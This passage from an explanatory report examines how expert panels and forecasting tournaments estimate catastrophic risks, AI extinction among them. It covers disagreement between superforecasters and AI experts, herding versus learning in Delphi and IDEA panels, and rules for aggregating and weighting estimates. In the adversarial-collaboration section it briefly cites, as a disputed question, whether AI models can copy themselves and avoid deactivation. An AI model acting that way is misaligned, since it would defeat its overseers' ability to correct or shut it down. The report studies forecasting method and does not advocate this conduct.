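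The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks but not all. There are millions of years of evidence on natural risks such as asteroids, and both groups put the chance of extinction from them by 2100 at about 0.004%. For nuclear war, the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction was again about seven times the superforecasters'.

A separate survey suggests that all of these figures may depend on how the organisers asked the question. Several hundred members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. The organisers then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true odds, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up with the rarest events removed from the list, several people chose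 the lowest number on offer. Respondents may have meant "very unlikely" both times, first in percentages and then in odds. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement, guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but when Karger gave his interview in 2024 nobody had tried the list on either group.

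### How far the argument moved them

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce forecasts both groups could accept. In the first private estimates, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

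Both medians fell, and the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further. If the two groups had been learning from each other, or just copying each other, the superforecasters' median should have risen, but it fell slightly.

Karger suggests that the experts' median forecast may have fallen because the superforecasters persuaded them or because growing news coverage of AI safety reassured them. The change passes a standard significance test, but he puts little weight on it because the test treats the forecasts as independent, and the participants had spent months talking to each other. Dropout could also explain the fall. Commenters on the announcement cite dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

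Karger followed the debates as they happened and saw both good and bad exchanges. Some participants pointed out facts that others had missed, and the others revised their forecasts. One of the worse exchanges stalled when an expert relied on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

### Why the gap survived

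The rewards may have been too weak. Nobody will be paid in 2100 for accurate forecasts, and the tournament paid people for persuading others but not for changing their own minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they were less likely to be embarrassed by their scores. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

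The pattern of extreme forecasts for distant dates fits this explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only after decades of progress. The overestimates are better evidence, since they suggest that some participants hadn't taken in what other people thought. However, Hadshar reports that superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting the experts' views, so the experts don't seem to have been alone in misreading the other side.

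Low engagement may also help explain why few minds changed. Former participants who commented on the announcement complained about the format more than the rewards. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. That person had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, and many of their notes seemed hasty. Another kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. The institute replies, in effect, that few minds changed even among the most active participants. That weakens the complaint but doesn't refute it, because the most active participants were still writing to strangers on a slow message board.

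Low trust would produce the same result. Hearing that 30 AI specialists put the risk at 3% should tell a superforecaster something, unless the specialists' opinions carry no information. Some superforecasters seem to have believed roughly that, perhaps because they thought people choose to study AI risk when they are already worried about it. Experts also had reason to discount the superforecasters, whose records came from questions about elections and gold prices. Neither suspicion is foolish, and the tournament could not test either.

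Different starting assumptions probably explain more of the disagreement. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests a general view about how fragile the world is. The two groups agreed much more about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. For AI having written three bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. In the written debates, the less worried participants expected regulation, or ordinary caution, to keep people from handing control to dangerous systems.

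Hadshar uses a survey taken after the tournament to try to work out how much of the gap would remain if both groups agreed on when powerful AI would arrive. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they assumed that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world as profoundly. Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

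But the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the chance of "human extinction" and didn't name AI as the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters had already put the chance of extinction from *all* causes at 1%, and the experts had put it at 6%. The rise may therefore come from the broader question, and the assumption about AI may have changed little or nothing. Respondents may still have had AI in mind, since the question began with it, but we can't tell from this survey how much of the disagreement is about dates.

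### How the forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

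Equal overall scores concealed differences between subjects. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
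| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depend on how quickly language models improved. Treated as a single event, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. If they were unrelated, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

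On climate technology, unlike AI, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on the four AI questions may therefore just reflect a tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field.

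Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. These rules did well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There were weak signs that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The no-change rule is still useless to a regulator worried about a first catastrophe, because it would be right every year until the catastrophe came.

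The institute had also hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters held particular views about long-term risk, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger had half expected this in 2024, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar forecasts for the next few years. Questions that both groups answered alike can't show which group is right. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

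Reciprocal scores, unlike accuracy, were related to how much risk participants saw. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure (16 people) had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (five people) had 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Weighting participants by reciprocal score would have removed most of the experts' concern. Hadshar warns against reading too much into the scores, because the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

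We can't tell from the tournament whether discussion made forecasts more accurate, which is what a panel designer would most like to know. Participants answered many different short-run questions at different times, so the institute had too few first-stage forecasts to compare with the final ones. Karger calls this a flaw of the project. Assigning fewer questions and requiring a private answer to each before the teams met would have fixed it.

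### Twenty-two people who disagreed on purpose

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Some of the 22 participants, described in the previous section, were very worried about AI and others hardly at all. The estimates in that section, 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics, come from Karger's interview. The abstract of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives 20% and 0.12%. In both cases, the worried group's estimate is more than 150 times the sceptics'.

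The organisers tested four possible explanations of the gap: poor engagement between participants, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations, and different views of the world that go well beyond AI. Karger rejects the first. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in his judgment, understood each other's arguments by the end, yet the two groups barely moved towards each other. He also found little support for the second explanation. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the work as an exploration of the limits of this method.

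The search for disputed questions that might settle the matter by 2030 produced a few candidates. One was whether an evaluator would find that AI models can copy themselves and avoid deactivation. The worried group also said their estimate would change a good deal depending on whether major powers fought a declared war lasting at least a year, perhaps because they thought a war would push governments to race ahead with AI.

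The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that systems outperforming humans in at least 95% of economically important fields would arrive by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Karger suspects that the two groups pictured different systems when they read the same definition.

He takes the groups' similar estimates for the next thousand years, 30% and 40%, as a sign that much of the dispute is about timing. But the thousand-year question covered extinction and also cases in which AI halves the human population and greatly reduces wellbeing. The sceptics' estimate rises from 0.1% to 30% partly because the period is longer and partly because the question covers more kinds of disaster, and the two figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

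The result is further evidence that too little engagement was not the main cause of the tournament participants' failure to agree. It applies less well to an ordinary panel, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly. Panellists who start at 1% and 4% may find it easier to revise their estimates.

### Resistance to herding, or failure to learn

Participants spent months reading each other's estimates, and the large gap that remained between the groups suggests that they did not herd across groups, but they could still have herded within them. The second stage put each participant in a team of like-minded people before they met the other side, which gave each camp time to settle on its own arguments, as the two groups in the IDEA pilot had done. One former participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Randomly assigning half of the participants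 to mixed teams from the start would have shown whether the order mattered.

If each group had considered the other as well informed as itself, both would have ended near 1.7%, the geometric mean of 6% and 0.5%. On a ratio scale, the experts moved a little over half of the way to 1.7%, and the superforecasters moved slightly away from it. At least one group must be wrong by a large factor, and four months of argument didn't settle which.

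Keeping an estimate after a hundred hours of discussion is a failure to learn only if there was something to learn, and the adversarial collaboration suggests there wasn't much. The best available question would close one point of a 25-point gap, so people who kept their estimates may have been responding sensibly to a lack of evidence. Stubbornness and the shortage of evidence probably both played a part, but the tournament's records don't show how much each contributed.

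The experts and the superforecasters did agree on some decisions. Both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers. A regulator may therefore get more agreement by asking a panel what to do than by asking how likely a disaster is, but it can't use the panel's answer to check a developer's 2% estimate.

The choice of panellists affected the probability estimate more than anything the organisers did with them. A regulator who asked only superforecasters would have got an estimate of 0.38%, while one who asked only AI experts would have got 3%, about eight times as high. Four months of teamwork, prizes and written rationales changed neither group's median by more than a factor of two.

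## How to tell herding from learning

Panellists who revise their estimates after seeing other people's may have learned something or may only have moved closer to the group. The estimates usually converge either way, so an examiner can't tell from a narrower spread which one happened. The difference matters because people who copy each other copy each other's mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody shares.

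### How many independent people a panel is worth

Suppose each panellist's error has variance v (the average of the squared error) and the errors of any two panellists have correlation r. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For n panellists that means n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, and averaging divides the total by n². The error variance of the panel's average is therefore

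v(r + (1 − r)/n)

Recruiting more people shrinks (1 − r)/n but leaves r as it was. The average of m people with unrelated errors has an error variance of v/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people the panel is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Panellists | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
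| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A panel of nine people, the size of SaferAI's ransomware panel, counts as five independent people if r is 0.1 and as fewer than two if r is 0.5. At r = 0.5, even a panel of 272, the size of the large Delphi study, counts as about two. A panel of any size counts as at most 1/r people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to panels of language models, which a later section covers.

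The formula implies that a regulator should recruit people from fields whose errors are less correlated. Suppose ten malware specialists trained alike and read the same developer's report, so that r is 0.5. Together they are worth 1.8 independent forecasters, and adding ten more like them would raise that only to 1.9. If the regulator instead replaced five of the original ten with insurance investigators, whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each other but at only 0.1 with the specialists' errors, the panel would be worth 2.9.

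The newcomers can help even if they are less accurate than the specialists. An eleventh specialist would cut the error variance of the panel's average from 0.55v to 0.545v. An outsider with an equal vote, whose errors had twice the variance but were unrelated to the specialists' errors, would cut it to 0.47v.

Nobody can estimate r from the panel's answers alone. The variance of the answers around their own average is about v(1 − r), so the panel looks more precise when its members share more of their error. At r = 0.9, an answer is typically only about a third as far from the panel's average as it is from the truth.

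An organiser can estimate r only from many questions with known answers, and the result may not carry over to AI risk. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed expert panels whose questions had known answers, and found that the experts' median forecasts were modestly dependent on each other and that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) reports that most mathematical methods for combining judgments still assume that the experts are independent.

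### What happens when people see each other's answers

Social influence can raise r, and several experiments have tested what it does to a group's accuracy. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students at a Zurich university into groups of 12 and seated them in separate cubicles. Each student gave five successive answers to each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Between answers, students saw nothing new on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's individual answers on the other two. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

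When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their own answers shrank greatly, but the error of the group's average didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more answer on each side of the middle to enclose it than when students worked alone. The students nevertheless became more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that shows how individuals can improve while their group doesn't. In squared distances,

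error of the average = average error of the individuals − spread of the answers

Suppose a step in an attack has a 60% chance of success, and three panellists estimate 20%, 40% and 90%. Their average is 50%, which has a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors average 967, which is that 100 plus the spread of 867 (the mean squared distance from the average). If everyone then moves halfway to the average, the estimates become 35%, 45% and 70%. The spread falls to 217 and the mean individual squared error to 317, about a third of its earlier value, but the panel's average is still 50%, ten points too low. So when an organiser reports that panellists became more accurate after feedback, herding alone may explain the improvement.

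*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment in which the average itself improved. Becker (2018) describes it in detail in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Of these, 320 worked alone. The rest joined networks of 40, where each person saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own answer twice. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one central person had many more than anyone else.

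In the evenly connected networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10%. People who revised their answers alone reduced their individual errors by only 3%, and their groups' averages did not significantly improve.

The average improved in the networks because people who began further from the truth changed their answers more, which moved the average toward the people who were more accurate. The correlation between a person's first error and the size of their revision was 0.41. Some of that correlation is automatic, since anyone far from the truth is probably far from the group and has more room to move, but 0.25 remained after Becker allowed for this.

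In the networks with a central person, the result depended on that person's first answer. When it pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%. When it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. A panel meeting with one dominant speaker has much the same structure.

People in both experiments saw only numbers, but Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let participants talk in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people had 20 seconds each to answer eight general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone.

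The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Thinking about a question again explains little of this improvement, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, the second answers reduced the error of the average by less than 3%.

Discussion brought group members closer together and pushed the groups further apart, as it did on the hardest tasks in the IDEA pilot. The audience's average still became more accurate, because averaging across groups cancels some of the mistakes each conversation introduces. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging second answers from people in different groups gave a 26% lower error than averaging the same number from whole groups.

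They drew these results from 280 groups with complete records, out of 946 possible ones, and limit their claim to general knowledge. No panellist can settle the chance that a criminal gang succeeds by remembering a fact, as someone can with the height of the Eiffel Tower.

### Why the results differ

The arguments people exchanged are part of the explanation. Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 students and asked how each group had reached its answers. On average, the students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, and rated averaging their estimates about 4. In the main experiment, the agreed answers were also more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident member.

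However, Becker's participants saw no arguments, and herding still improved their averages. Copying helps a group's average when the people who know least do most of the copying.

Another possible reason is the size of the experiments. Becker's simulations suggest that the study by Lorenz and colleagues was too small to detect an improvement like the one he found. The error in their groups did fall slightly, mainly where students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to luck in the feedback. A few students guessed enormous numbers, so the first guesses at the 198 murders had an ordinary average of 838 and a geometric mean of 174. Seeing such high averages pulled the low guesses up towards the truth.

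The distribution of the first estimates seems to matter more generally. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation, where some members have more influence than others, the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that its effect can reverse. Groups did better with equal influence when the first estimates spread symmetrically around a middle value, but with unequal influence when a few estimates were wildly high. The extra weight usually goes to someone with an ordinary estimate, which dilutes the wild ones.

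Panels on AI risk produce lopsided estimates of this kind, especially for the number of attackers and the damage they do. The mean of such estimates may become more accurate after a discussion only because the group persuaded an outlier to lower their estimate. The median of the private estimates would have limited the outlier's effect without a meeting. The outlier may also be right, like the panellist in the Delphi example who knew the developer's tests were weak.

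*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of Delphi in the laboratory and found that a group's accuracy also depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently and wrongly. When confident people are wrong and hold on to their answers, they pull the group away from the truth. This is a problem for the proposal in Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, to take people's resistance to influence into account when combining their estimates. Whether success on hacking puzzles predicts success in real attacks may well be a tricky question.

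### Tests on a panel's record

An examiner can start with the figure panellists saw between rounds. If it was the median, and people only moved part of the way towards it, the median can't have changed, because nobody crossed it. The examiner can also calculate what share of the distance to the median each panellist covered. In the Delphi example, everyone covered half each time. People who respond to evidence cover different shares, and some move past the median or away from it.

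If the median does move, something else influenced the panel, but it may not have been evidence. On the fourth task of the IDEA pilot, group A's median rose by five points, either because an argument persuaded the group or because the group followed its highest member. The examiner should check whether the final answers cluster around one person's first estimate. In Becker's networks with a central person, the gap between that person's first answer and the group's average had a correlation of 0.92 with the group's movement.

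Written reasons help separate these explanations. A reader who doesn't know which way each estimate moved can sort the revisions into those that cite a fact or argument missing from the panellist's first rationale, those that mention only the group's numbers, and those with no explanation. People can invent reasons after changing their minds, so the reader should also ask whether the reason justifies a move of that size. An organiser can get stronger evidence by showing half the panel only the group's reasons and the other half only its numbers. If the half that saw numbers moves just as far, the reasons probably had little effect.

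To find out whether the less accurate panellists moved more, the organiser has to include questions with known answers that the panellists haven't seen, and ask them in every round. The examiner then compares each person's first error with the size of their revision, allowing for how far their first estimate was from the group's figure, as Becker did. Nine panellists answering one question would be too few, since a correlation of 0.35 could easily arise by chance. Ten questions would give 90 pairs of numbers, and a link as strong as Becker's 0.25 could just about be distinguished from chance.

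When there are no such questions, the examiner can at least check how panellists with evidence the others lacked changed their estimates. If the one panellist who had used the developer's test equipment moved further towards the group than anyone else, the panel probably lost information.

When the answers are known, an examiner can also compare how fast the spread and the error shrank. A faster fall in the spread doesn't prove herding, because it happens in nearly every panel. Becker's evenly connected networks became more accurate, yet their spread shrank by 43% and the error of their average by only 10%.

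A better test is whether the spread still reflects the size of the error. Before those networks exchanged answers, their averages were typically 0.69 standard deviations from the truth. Afterwards they were 0.62 of the original standard deviations away, but the standard deviation had shrunk to about 0.57 of its first size, so the truth was about 1.1 of the new standard deviations away. The averages had become more accurate, but the spread had become a more misleading guide to their error. A regulator who takes the central figure from the last round should still take the range of uncertainty from the first.

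The remaining test needs separate groups that read the same evidence and never communicate. If the members of each group only average their numbers, the gap between the groups' averages stays the same. The gap narrows if the evidence persuades everyone in the same direction. It widens if each group follows its own argument or its own most persuasive member, as seems to have happened in the IDEA pilot. A widening gap means that a regulator shouldn't rely on any one group. The discussion may still have helped, since the groups in Buenos Aires also moved apart and their combined answer improved.

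Agreement between groups is good evidence that no single speaker or facilitator produced the answer, but the groups could still share an error from material they all read. The two teams that forecast American COVID-19 deaths without communicating agreed closely, and both forecasts were too low.

Splitting a panel into separate meetings also limits the damage if people herd. Suppose a meeting raises the correlation between its members' errors to 0.9, while the correlation between people in different meetings stays at 0.1. By the formula above, nine people in one meeting count as 1.1 independent people, and the same nine in three meetings of three count as 2.6. A good discussion also makes each person more accurate, which the formula leaves out.

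### The records to keep, and how the designs rank

Every organiser needs to keep the panellists' unaltered first-round estimates, a code linking each person's answers across rounds, and the answers to questions with known outcomes. The other records an examiner needs depend on the design.

| Design | Further records | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The exact summary each person saw in each round, a reason for every change, and the last answers of people who left | Repeated exposure to the same median |
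| IDEA protocol | The time of each first estimate, who sat in which group, a transcript showing who spoke when, and a reason for every second estimate | A dominant speaker or a slanted facilitator |
| Forecasting tournament | Every forecast with its time, the crowd or team figure on screen at that moment, and one forecast from before either was visible | Months of exposure to the crowd's figure |

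All three designs protect the first-round estimate equally well if the organiser collects it before showing anyone else's. After that, Delphi, as organisers usually run it, protects independence best. Panellists do not hear a confident colleague. Almaatouq and colleagues also treat influence in a Delphi as spread relatively evenly. The examiner can read the summary the panellists read, so there is little doubt about what could have swayed them.

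Delphi's weakness is its repeated rounds. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an online guessing game in which the median individual error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. If a panel on AI risk behaves similarly, a third round exposes people to the group again and improves their answers very little.

The IDEA protocol ranks second for independence. Panellists revise only once, but they do so after a conversation in which one person can sway the others without the record showing it. Using separate groups and keeping a transcript would bring it close to Delphi. This ranking doesn't cover accuracy, and the audience in Buenos Aires got better answers by giving up independence within each group.

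Of the three methods, tournaments make it hardest to tell herding from learning when forecasters can see a crowd or team forecast, because they may return to it for months. An examiner has to reconstruct what each person had seen before each forecast, and competition for prizes or reputation can distort forecasts even when nobody copies. But only tournaments routinely include questions whose answers become known, whereas a Delphi or IDEA organiser has to add such questions deliberately. If a tournament hid everyone's forecasts until the question closed, they would be as independent as those in the first round of a Delphi, and the examiner could also measure their error.

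## Turning many estimates into one figure

Collecting answers privately and running separate meetings both protect each panellist's independent judgement. Someone still has to combine the answers into one number, and for rare events the choice of rule for combining them can change the result more than the choice of panel design.

### Seven estimates and three answers

Suppose seven panellists re-estimate the developer's 2% figure and give yearly probabilities of 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their mean is about 3.8% and their median is 0.2%. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. An analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the seventh root of the product of the seven odds and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 0.39%.

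A regulator who uses the mean will conclude that the developer's figure is about half what it should be, while one who uses the median will conclude that it is ten times too high. The mean is 19 times the median. This gap is much larger than the effect of debate in the 2022 tournament, which at most halved a group's median.

| Rule | All seven panellists | Without the one who said 20% | Without the one who said 0.01% |
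|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Median | 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.39% | 0.19% | 0.71% |

The panellist who said 20% accounts for three-quarters of the mean. Very low answers hardly affect the mean but strongly affect the geometric mean of odds. If the lowest panellist had said one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the mean would still be 3.8%, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.39% to 0.20%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other six panellists said.

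People often recommend the median because it depends on the middle answer, so one extreme answer can't move it far. But this protection is weak in a small panel with wide gaps between answers. Here, removing the lowest panellist raises the median from 0.2% to 0.6%, the midpoint between 0.2% and the next answer, 1%.

On most tournament questions, the choice of aggregation rule barely matters. If seven forecasters say 55%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%, the mean and the median are both 70% and the geometric mean of odds is 71%. Aggregation habits that work well on these questions can therefore fail badly on questions about catastrophes.

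### When each rule makes sense

The mean of the seven panellists' estimates, 3.8%, is the average risk someone would arrive at by picking a panellist at random and adopting their estimate. It therefore suits a regulator who thinks any of the seven could be right and can't tell which. It also suits decisions about expected losses. If the attack would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $38 million a year using the mean and $2 million using the median.

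Another advantage of the mean is that the means of the parts add up to the mean of the total. Suppose three panellists estimate the chances of two kinds of attack that can't both happen. The first says 1% for each, the second says 1% and 4%, and the third says 4% and 1%. The median is 1% for each kind, which suggests a total of 2%, but the panellists' own totals are 2%, 5% and 5%, with a median of 5%. The mean is 2% for each kind, and the mean total is 4%.

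The geometric mean of odds makes sense if panellists' errors are multiplicative, so that one person's tenfold overestimate offsets another's tenfold underestimate. It also doubles when a test result doubles everyone's odds, so the organiser can update the combined figure without going back to the panel. The odds implied by the panel's mean probability would rise by a factor of only about 1.8.

None of these arguments shows whether the panellist who said 20% is right. That person may know that the developer's tests were weak, or may have given a probability for the next decade instead of the next year. An organiser who plans to use the mean should therefore take particular care to question whoever gave the highest estimate, since that estimate will largely determine the result.

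### Pushing an average towards the extremes

Averages of probabilities are often too cautious, and extremising corrects this by moving them toward 0% or 100%. Suppose a question starts at 50% and each of three forecasters finds a different piece of evidence that on its own justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would reach about 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right and extremising would count that article more than once.

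Extremising suits geopolitical tournaments because forecasters pick up different news, and the organisers can use hundreds of resolved questions to decide how far to push the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, when forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push is more likely to improve one common kind of average than to worsen it. It also shows that extremising won't always help.

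Extremizing usually pushes probabilities below 50% towards zero and those above 50% towards one. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that the push should instead start from the base rate. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means the forecasters have found reasons to think rain is more likely than usual, so an analyst should raise the figure.

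The difference is large for catastrophes. The new odds are b × (o/b)^a, where o is the panel's average odds, b is the odds at the base rate and a is the strength of the push. The table applies a push of 1.5 to the panel's 0.39%.

| Starting point for the push | Extremised figure |
|---|---|
| 50%, the usual choice | 0.024% |
| A base rate of 1% a year | 0.24% |
| A base rate of 0.05% a year | 1.1% |

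Extremising the panel's figure with the tournament recipe would cut it by a factor of sixteen, while extremising it relative to a base rate of 0.05% for such attacks would nearly triple it. Analysts normally estimate the base rate from many similar questions, but none exist for a first catastrophe. The panellists have probably also read the same few reports, which weakens the case for extremising at all. A regulator should leave this step out.

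### Weighting panellists by their record

All the rules so far weight every panellist equally. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to people who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The organiser asks each expert seed questions from the expert's own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the range into four bands, and if the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in them.

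For N seed questions, let s be the share of true answers in a band and p the share that should be there. The analyst adds up the four bands to get

T = 2N × sum of s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. With 20 seed questions, about two answers should fall outside the expert's 90% intervals. If the answers are evenly spread, the score is 0.62 when four fall outside, 0.10 when six do and 0.006 when eight do.

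An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the method also rewards precision. For each question, the analyst sets a range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin at each end. The information score is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the four bands, where p is a band's probability and r is its share of the range. On a range from 0 to 100, a cautious expert who answers 10, 30 and 60 scores 0.41, and a bolder one who answers 25, 30 and 40 scores 1.46.

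An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. If those answers are typical of the two experts, and the cautious one missed four of the 20 answers and the bold one eight, the cautious expert gets about 29 times the weight of the bold one. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and organisers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves one or two people with nearly all the weight.

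### Whether the weights help

The scores seem to measure some aspect of expertise. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), teachers at a technical institution scored better than their students on technical questions. The paper also describes an early comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but notes that the comparison used the method's own measure and the same questions that had set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the weights would do on other questions and whether the method encourages experts to report honestly.

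In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested whether performance weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. In each of 49 newer studies, they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for the possible ways of splitting the set. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. This is much better evidence, but performance was still measured as calibration times information, which favours a method designed to maximise that product.

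The weighted forecasts performed better overall than the equal-weight ones because they were more precise, but they were somewhat less well calibrated, with average calibration scores of 0.43 against 0.54. A regulator who worries about missing a catastrophe may not want to give up calibration for narrower intervals.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly swapped the panellists' answers to each question, 1,000 times per study. If experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better calibrated than others, but identifying them from a short test is hard. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight under at least one split of the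 questions, and seven of those eight received all the weight under some splits and none under others.

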